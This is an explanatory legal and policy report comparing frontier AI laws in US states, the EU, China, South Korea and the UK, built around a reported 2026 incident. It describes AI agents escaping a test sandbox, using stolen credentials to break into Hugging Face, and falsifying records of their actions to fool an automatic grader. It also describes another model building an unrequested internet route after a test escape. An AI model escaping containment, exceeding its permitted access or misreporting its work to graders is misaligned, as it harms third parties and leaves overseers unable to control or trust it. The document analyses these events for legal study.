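The 72-hour deadlines also start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In the other two states it can start earlier, when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has happened. New York also requires more detail in the safety framework. A large developer there needs the new office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months, and Illinois also gives its agency a say in the schedule. These New York details come from the Assembly's version of the amending bill (New York State Assembly, 2026). The attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, and private citizens can't sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher of guides to risk and insurance.

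The bill amending New York's law uses the same catastrophic risk thresholds as California: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Summaries of the New York law can be out of date. Levi and colleagues give it a threshold of 100 people and a test based on $100 million in computing costs, neither of which is in the amending bill.

The most important addition in Illinois is the yearly audit. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire a third-party auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially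 complied, describes any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Levi and colleagues describe this as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, but the wording covers only the requirements of "this Section", which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so no provision directly requires the auditor to look for incidents that the developer should have reported. An auditor could still look into such incidents indirectly, because the developer must follow its framework, which must set out how it identifies and responds to incidents.

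Illinois also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a yearly disclosure statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts. These developers must pay a share of the cost of running the disclosure system. Penalties rise to $3 million for each violation after the first.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern who would do such checking. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state designate private expert bodies to certify AI models and give developers of certified models some protection against injury lawsuits. Neither original text required frontier developers to be audited, so the bills would complement a rule like Illinois's rather than replace it.

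Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers will operate their models in all three states. That is a fair description of the paperwork requirements. The laws also share a definition of an incident, so any gap in that definition affects all three states.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a critical safety incident?

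Politico and KQED both reported that the attack fell outside California's rules, but Arnold and Llerena found the answer "far from clear". The definition has four parts, and an event needs to fit only one of them. These parts are worded the same in SB 53, SB 315 and the New York bill.

**Model weights.** An incident occurs when someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury". This part of the definition does not cover a theft that injures nobody, however dangerous the model. It would not apply even if OpenAI's agents had stolen a frontier model's weights from Hugging Face, because neither company has reported any injury.

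**Catastrophic harm.** The definition includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Under the act, such a risk can arise from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades its developer's control. The July attack involved both, but it was too small to qualify. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Property includes intangible property, so stolen data could count towards the total, but a fall in a company's share value could not. The losses that the two companies describe are far below $1 billion.

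**Loss of control.** The third category is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The acts don't define loss of control, and whether OpenAI lost control in July depends on which scientific or European definition is used. Either way, this category doesn't cover what happened in July, again because nobody was injured.

**Deception of the developer** is the only category that doesn't require harm. It applies when a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. Deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count, and the episode must also demonstrate that catastrophic risk has "materially increased".

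When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to deceive OpenAI by hiding what they were doing. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, but could also be described as simply using every available means to finish a task. The outside inquiry published on 26 August provided better evidence. It found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, apparently to fool the automatic grader.

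That evidence makes deception easier to argue, but the act requires the deception to be the means by which the model subverts the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents escaped from their sandbox by exploiting a software flaw, which subverted a control without obviously deceiving anybody. They aimed their false records at the grader, which scores answers and arguably isn't a control. A lawyer for the state could reply that a company monitors thousands of agents through software, so falsifying the records deceives the company, and that using stolen credentials on OpenAI's internal systems is a form of impersonation. OpenAI could answer that the falsifications were small trials, were never directed at a human reader, and played no part in the escape. The deception of Hugging Face doesn't help the state's case, since the act concerns deception of the developer.

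The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the behaviour mentioned just before those words: deceiving the developer to get round its controls. Kodama and Chen also read it as an exception for tests meant to bring out deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. It wasn't designed to find out whether the models would trick OpenAI, let alone attack another company. Arnold and Llerena likewise think that the test arguably falls outside the exception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that reading is too broad.

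The exception would apply more plausibly to an Anthropic test. According to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet, which nobody had requested. A developer could reasonably argue that the test was designed to elicit the escape, but would have more trouble arguing the same about the route to the internet.

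Arnold and Llerena think the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. They point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, so "materially" would mean very little if that were enough. The July attack caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, and they consider it far from an event with mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

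One can reasonably argue that the attack did qualify. SB 53 requires an event that demonstrates increased risk, and an event can do that without causing much damage, as a near miss between two airliners does. Besides a gain in hacking ability, the attack showed that hundreds of agents could coordinate a break-in and that both the barriers and the monitoring meant to contain them had failed. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes, which include telling the government when dangerous capabilities emerge. But the act gives no baseline for measuring the increase, and courts have no settled method for estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

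On balance, Arnold and Llerena's answer is better than a flat no. The words "bodily injury" and the billion-dollar threshold rule out three of the four limbs, but the exception for evaluations probably doesn't rule out the fourth. It is still open to dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI in order to escape its controls, and whether the episode revealed a material rise in catastrophic risk. A cautious company would have filed a report, but one that preferred not to could have found respectable legal grounds for staying silent. The developer makes that judgement first, with information that the state doesn't have.

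The same analysis applies to the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Without an injury or enormous losses, a duty to report them would depend on whether the models had deceived Anthropic itself, not just the organisations they broke into.

### When the deadline would have started

If the attack qualified, the reporting deadline depended on when OpenAI discovered it. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI says its staff made the connection, California's 15 days ran until 4 August. Under the 72-hour rule that will apply in New York and Illinois, the deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI told the public in a blog post on 21 July, within either period, but a blog post isn't a report to the state.

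The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in late May and on 27 June complicate this. Under California's wording, OpenAI could say that it hadn't discovered an incident because nobody had understood what was happening. That defence would be weaker in the other two states, where learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred is enough. It's still unclear whether facts held separately by different teams would count, because the acts don't define when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, has learned something.

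Under SB 53, the state can also penalise a large developer for not following its own safety framework, whether or not a reportable incident takes place. If OpenAI's framework promised a certain level of monitoring or a certain response to alerts, the company's failures between May and July could count as violations even though nobody was injured. The result would depend on how specific those promises were, because it is harder to show that a developer broke a general commitment.

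### How the definition became so narrow

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes that the bill's backers made to address opponents' concerns. One change limited certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. Others dropped independent audits that would have been required from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The backers also replaced public assessments of risk from internal use with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services.

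The legislature added a requirement of harm elsewhere but not to the deception limb, which suggests that it wanted at least one kind of warning sign reported before anyone got hurt. This history also weakens any argument that the other limbs cover a harmless loss of control.

Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong and that he had worked with Governor Newsom on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. He also said the work wasn't finished. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

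Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events from which the government can learn something about risk. A developer would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if no harm followed. Companies would have to send many minor reports, and officials might miss the important ones, so Arnold and Llerena would keep most reports short and allow more time for those that aren't urgent. They would also let an agency adjust the categories by regulation as it learns which events matter. Agencies would also need powers to investigate, because the current forms wouldn't have answered the main questions about July, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before.

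### OpenAI's request to extend SB 53

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training and testing. This would address a weakness in the law. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they release a model, and the duties that cover internal models mostly produce confidential summaries. Arnold and Llerena had also argued in July for paying more attention to non-public models, since developers often run their most capable systems internally first, with fewer safeguards.

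The duty to report incidents already applies to unreleased frontier models, and the official form includes a question about internal use, so extending the act's coverage wouldn't by itself have settled whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported. The doubt in July was whether the attack fit the act's list of harms and conditions. Unless the legislature also changes that list, a similar attack during training would raise the same doubts about deception and catastrophic risk.

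Critics said OpenAI's proposal would protect incumbents. A company with large safety and legal teams can absorb new duties more easily than a rival training its first frontier model. The criticism is somewhat persuasive for well-funded newcomers that cross the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. It is less persuasive for ordinary start-ups, which fall below that threshold and have no duties under the act. The revenue test also spares smaller frontier developers most of the work. An extension that removed or lowered those thresholds would deserve more suspicion than one that kept them. Even if OpenAI stood to gain commercially, that alone would not make the rule a bad one.

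A quick change to California's law was unlikely because the legislature had until 31 August to pass ordinary bills in its 2025–26 session, and a new legislature convenes in December. The review required by SB 53 may not help either. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the law doesn't list the definition of a critical safety incident for review.

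### What is known about compliance

The public can see whether a company has published a framework and a transparency report, but can much less easily tell whether it follows the framework or reports its incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised SB 53 in November 2025 for having no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. From 2028 the Illinois audits should provide a regular check on frameworks, at least for companies that operate there.

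Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, according to KQED. That doesn't establish whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53 or, if it did, whether it agreed that the law required one. Litigation can make such records public, and California has sued over the 2026 incidents, as a later section describes.

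Other companies' silence is no better as evidence. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, though METR had already found unsanctioned agent behaviour across the major developers. Some of those events may have fallen below the legal threshold, and others may be in confidential files. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers may be unable to tell whether it includes the attack on Hugging Face.

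## What do the European Union and other countries require?

The European Union regulates the most capable AI models more strictly than any American state does. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the accompanying code of practice asks them to report a serious cyberattack within five days, even if nobody is hurt. But the Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. South Korea has a similar but lighter law. China mostly regulates services offered to the public, and the United Kingdom has no law on frontier models.

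### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Article 51 classifies the most capable of these as models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model trained with less computation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that no American state law covers as many models or as many kinds of risk and harm as the AI Act.

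Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Article 55 doesn't specify what counts as an adequate evaluation or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, was meant to supply those details.

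### How the Code turns the duties into a cycle

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process until they are. Every signatory must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the Code defines broadly enough to include losing the ability to direct a model reliably.

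AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that a developer identifying risks must consider the model's tendencies and the tools it has access to, as well as its capabilities. Tendencies and tools both mattered in July 2026, when agents that tended to look for ways to cheat found a route to the internet.

To analyse a risk, the developer tests the model and gathers evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as forecasts. It sets out how harm could occur, which the Code calls risk modelling, and then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For loss of control, for example, an agent might escape its sandbox, steal credentials and run copies of itself on somebody else's servers. AI Frontiers calls this approach a major advance, because companies had previously mostly tested whether a model had reached a given level of capability.

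The developer judges whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the result with risk tiers that it must define in advance. This makes the tiers harder to change when a launch date is near, but the developer still sets them itself. AI Frontiers contrasts this with American aviation rules, which limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Regulators have no comparable figure for AI, and nobody has the accident data to calculate one.

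The developer records its general method in a framework, applies it to each model in a model report, and must publish summaries of both. The Code also normally requires independent outsiders to evaluate a new model, with an exception for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed. The Act itself contains no such requirement, as CSIS notes. Kodama and Chen add that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model and, where security allows, a version with few safeguards. The Code therefore encourages tests that are dangerous if the sandbox fails to contain the model. OpenAI's test in July used models with few safeguards.

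The Code's security rules partly address that danger. Signatories must protect their models against insiders as well as outside attackers, and insider threats include a model that tries to copy out its own weights.

### Who signed the Code, and what signing does

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories of its safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign. Article 55 of the Act lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but it reserves the "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company complies with the Act, for those that follow formal European standards. AI Frontiers, however, says that companies following the Code also get this presumption.

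A developer that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission suggests that such a developer compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that the developer may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta's refusal to sign therefore makes compliance less convenient but doesn't exempt the company from any duty. The Commission can punish only a breach of the Act, so breaking the Code doesn't lead directly to a fine.

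### Incident reports

The deadline for a first report depends on the kind of harm.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A fatality | 10 days |
| Grave damage to the environment, to property, or to people's health or basic rights | 15 days |

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must include the root cause and the chain of events, whereas California's form covers far less.

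The second row matters most for the Hugging Face attack. AI Frontiers lists cyberattacks among the breaches that a signatory must report, and a breach need not cause an injury or a billion dollars of damage to qualify. The Code's deadline runs from when a company learns that its model was involved. If the attack was reportable, and if OpenAI first learned this on 20 July, as it says, the report was due by 25 July. California's deadline, if it applied at all, was ten days later.

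The Code's cybersecurity category has a weaker legal basis than the others, though, because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list cybersecurity breaches as such. It lists death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI accepted the wider category when it signed the Code. A company that hadn't signed could argue that it had to report a data theft only if the theft seriously harmed property or breached somebody's fundamental rights.

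### Does the Act reach a model used only inside the company?

The Act gives OpenAI a good defence for its research model. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release. AI Frontiers concludes that the Code doesn't cover a model trained and used only for a company's own AI research, and calls this a crucial gap in addressing loss of control.

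Other passages support a wider reading. Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its release and use. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen while the model is still in training. The guidelines refer to evaluations "throughout the entire model lifecycle". Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

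Most of these passages are consistent if the Act covers only models that the developer brings to market at some point. For those models, the Commission can reasonably examine how the company handled the risks during development. This reading explains the references to development and the life cycle, and it still gives the research exemption some effect. OpenAI didn't plan to sell the research model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents, so on this reading the Act never covered that model.

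The Commission would have two replies. The first is that Recital 97 says the obligations should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's safety tests are essential to its products, or that taking data from another company's servers affected people's rights. Both arguments stretch the recital's wording, and a recital can't override an article. The second reply is that the exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a closed test.

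The Commission's case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that ran the other agents, because the research exemption is harder to invoke for a model that customers can already use, at least if OpenAI offered it in the EU. OpenAI could answer that it never released the version with its safeguards disabled. The guidelines weaken that answer, because they treat a developer's later changes to a model as part of the same model's life. OpenAI probably had a duty to report what Sol did but no clear duty to report what the research model did, though the two acted together. It would be odd for the law to split one attack this way, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether it does.

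### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaching these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order the company to withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

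According to a 2025 article in AI Frontiers, even fines of this size are unlikely to deter companies that spend far more than they earn. An order to withdraw a model would probably worry them more, since it would cut off revenue from the whole EU market.

The Commission sent requests for information in August 2026, within weeks of gaining these powers. A request isn't an accusation, and a company that answers fully may hear nothing more. But the Commission can fine a company for a false or misleading answer, so the request obliges the company to put its account on record. That account may at first be more useful than a quick penalty to a regulator trying to find out what happened inside a laboratory.

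The attack took place three weeks before the enforcement powers began. OpenAI's duties under Article 55 already applied in July, so a breach that month would still have been unlawful. But the delay in enforcement gives the company an argument against a fine for July, and a weaker one against a fine for any failure that continued into August.

### The separate rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems and interrupt them, for example with a stop button. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, such as choosing job applicants or running a medical device, and not on how capable the underlying model is. EU legislators postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Reports that the EU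 has postponed its AI rules refer to this part of the Act.

The postponement did not affect Article 55. The postponed rules would not have covered the Hugging Face attack anyway, because a hacking test in a company's own laboratory isn't one of the listed uses. Neither set of rules provides for compensation to victims or prison sentences. Later sections discuss the EU's law on defective products, which covers compensation, and Italy's new criminal offences, which carry prison sentences.

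### China

China's main rules in force, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023. They make providers responsible for the content their systems produce and require security assessments of services that could influence public opinion. They expressly exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. An internal test like OpenAI's would be more clearly exempt there than in the EU.

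Chinese officials discuss loss of control mainly in guidance. A national standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. The committee's September 2025 revision includes preventing loss of control among its principles. The framework recommends measures for developers but is not legally binding.

The legislature has also amended the Cybersecurity Law. An article in force since January 2026 commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it imposes no specific duty on developers. A general AI law is still being planned. Until one passes, a break-in would fall mainly under ordinary cybersecurity rules. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report significant incidents on their own systems within hours. In a case like July's, the company under attack would have to report quickly, whether or not it knew that an AI agent was responsible.

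### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. Under Article 32, companies must identify, assess and mitigate the risks of very large AI systems throughout their life cycle. They must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. A government decree sets the computing threshold for these systems at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and adds further conditions.

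The Act can apply to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market or Korean users. However, it defines an AI developer as a business that develops AI and provides it to others. As in the EU, this leaves doubt about whether the law covers a model that stays in the laboratory, despite the reference to the whole life cycle.

The maximum administrative fine is small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that breaches Article 32 can be fined only if it disobeys a ministry order to correct the problem. The order and the publicity around it would matter far more to a frontier developer than the fine.

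### Why the United Kingdom has no AI law

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only with the developers' consent. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute isn't a regulator and that no statute guarantees it access to models or requires companies to disclose incidents. Voluntary access has already failed once, when Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

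UK ministers have traditionally said they need not legislate because other laws already apply. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords in November 2025 that AI "is already regulated in the UK" by a range of existing rules. This is true of uses such as lending or medicine, which have their own regulators, but no sector regulator is responsible for a model that escapes during a test.

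The timetable is another obstacle. Keir Starmer's government promised AI legislation but never introduced it. His successor, Andy Burnham, took office in July 2026, two months after the parliamentary session began, and Mondaq doesn't expect the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its bills, before late 2027. A government can introduce a bill mid-session if it wants one badly enough, so the timetable is a better explanation for a late bill than for the lack of one. Disagreement within government may matter more. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

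Ministers also prefer international rules, because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. This is a good reason not to rely on British law alone, but a weaker reason to have no British law, since the EU and South Korea regulate foreign developers that do business in their markets.

Two British parliamentary committees have asked for legislation. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill that would match the "scale and seriousness" of the threat to human rights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British law. Three are closely related to the events of July: there are no controls on training and internal use, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to halt a dangerous deployment.

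### The "kill switch"

Some parliamentarians have tried to fill the last of these gaps through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced to protect essential services. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a last-resort power to shut down data centres. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), makes the case for this power in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power and called it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

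Under the Lords version, a minister could order the shutdown of an AI system or a data centre that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The government refused, and the Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026).

That reply is correct but only partly answers the proposal. A British order could not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face unless they were running on computers in Britain. But it could stop a system running there, or cut off a British hospital's connection to a misbehaving one, and the amendment's supporters had such emergencies in mind. A more practical difficulty is that a minister has to know about the danger before using the switch, and in July even OpenAI's leaders learned of it too late.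 A shutdown power would therefore be of limited use without a duty to report incidents.

Shutdown requirements have had a mixed reception in the United States. California's SB 1047 included one, but CSIS, whose analysis ends in June 2026, finds none in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. ITPro reports that US lawmakers proposed new measures, including an "AI Kill Switch Act", after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The British amendments can still proceed without government support, but their chances are poor. Other peers have proposed narrower changes to the same bill. Lord Tarassenko wants to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, and Lord Birt wants a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government has so far rejected, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

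### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel presented a more far-reaching bill on 8 September 2026. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted, would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in the UK. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning the resources and inputs that could help someone build such a system.

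According to Mondaq, the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Defining it by its effects avoids an argument over how to measure intelligence, but it makes the ban hard to apply in advance. A developer may not know what a system can do until it exists, and by then the developer would already have committed the offence. In practice, the bill would rely mostly on the rules on precursors, and their effect would depend on where officials set the limits.

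The July agents probably wouldn't have met the bill's definition, which is aimed at a later and worse stage of the problem. They bypassed one company's controls and broke into another's servers, but they didn't stop any public authority from doing its job.

Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. But ministers were exploring targeted action on risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

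The bill was due to have its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November 2026, but this did not take place. Sobel's bill isn't among the 22 private members' bills that UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists for that day, or the 28 that UK Parliament lists for 4 December. Private members' bills come from MPs who aren't ministers, and the Commons usually debates them on a small number of Fridays. It rarely reaches those near the bottom of the list. On 13 November, 13 of the 22 bills belonged to a single MP. A bill without government support can wait until the session ends and it lapses.

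Burnham has become more outspoken about the danger. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though the Institute was highly uncertain about this. The Prime Minister's Office announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and four principles for an international "Manchester Compact" that he hopes to agree when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. One principle is that developers should report incidents quickly. For now this is a request, and a developer that did not report an AI system's escape in a British laboratory would not be breaking any AI law.

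## Who pays when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended?

A company can owe compensation for harm it did not intend. Someone injured by an AI system can sue the developer or the business that used the system for carelessness and, in some places, for supplying a defective product. Victims who lose only money are in a much weaker position. Hugging Face is one of them, since its known losses in July 2026 were copied data, exposed credentials and repair work.

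In the United States, the Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). Legal experts are less confident. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for damage caused by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be.

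### Negligence

A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can award compensation. According to Yale law professor Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

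Intent isn't one of these elements. A driver who hits a pedestrian while reading a text message didn't mean to hurt anyone but still has to pay. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*, Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, draws a comparison with a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to attack anybody, but knew that it could.

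Hugging Face would have a good case on breach, because OpenAI failed to act on warning signs in May and June. Causation is more open to argument, because Hugging Face would have to show that a reasonable response to those warnings would have prevented the attack. OpenAI could point out that its repairs in early July failed within days, so another limited repair might have failed too. Hugging Face could reply that a reasonable company would have stopped the test altogether.

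The claim's weakest point is that the loss is purely financial. Courts readily impose a duty to avoid injuring people or damaging their property, but they impose a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, because they fear that one careless act could create liability to an unlimited number of people. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away, and the businesses recovered nothing in negligence.

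Hugging Face might argue that the agents damaged its property when they altered a private code repository, though the law is unsettled on whether changed data counts as damaged property. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging Face may have a claim for breach of contract, depending on the terms between them. The bar on recovering purely financial loss doesn't apply to contract claims.

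Ramakrishnan calls the gap that this rule leaves the "remedial black-hole problem". In his example, a developer carelessly builds an AI sales agent, which malfunctions and defrauds a consumer. A human salesman would be liable for fraud, which is an intentional tort and covers financial loss. The agent isn't a legal person and can't be sued. Its developer had no intent to defraud, and negligence law doesn't cover the consumer's financial loss, so nobody pays. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees the same gap. Stanciuc reports his warning that an agent could behave in ways that would make a person a criminal, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible.

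Ramakrishnan would have judges fill the gap by widening developers' duty of care. Developers would have to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Breaking into another company's servers fits that description well. But the duty could help a company in Hugging Face's position only if courts applied it to internal tests as well as releases.

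### What could the developer foresee?

A defendant need only guard against risks that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Once intent is set aside, most of the argument in a negligence case over an AI agent is likely to be about whether the harm was foreseeable. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact sequence of events.

Developers have made it difficult for themselves to claim that such harm surprised them. Hawthorne (2026), writing for lawyers in October, noted that leaders of prominent AI companies had recently said that even the most sophisticated safeguards might not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions and harming third parties. A claimant can read such statements to a jury. OpenAI has called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", and the scale of the July attack may well have been both.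 It is harder to say the same of the general kind of harm, in which an agent leaves its test environment and reaches systems it had no right to enter, because employees had already watched part of it happen.

A developer can still argue that warning that agents may do unauthorised things covers too many possible events to point to any particular precaution. Specific internal evidence, such as OpenAI's monitoring alert of 27 June, is therefore more useful to a claimant than a chief executive's speech about the dangers of AI.

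Businesses that buy AI systems have a better argument than developers do that they couldn't foresee a failure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. A hospital that has never tested a model's behaviour can rely on this more easily than the company that trained and tested it. If the hospital ignored a warning from the developer, responsibility shifts towards the hospital. A warning to customers doesn't shift responsibility to an outsider who never received it.

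### The Hand formula

Foreseeing a risk doesn't oblige a company to spend any amount of money on preventing it. A well-known test of how much care is due comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability.

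Suppose that round-the-clock monitoring of a test environment costs $400,000 per test. All the figures here are invented.

| Situation | Reduction in the probability of a break-out | Loss if it happens | Expected loss avoided | Careless not to monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier trouble | 0.5 percentage points | $50 million | $250,000 | No |
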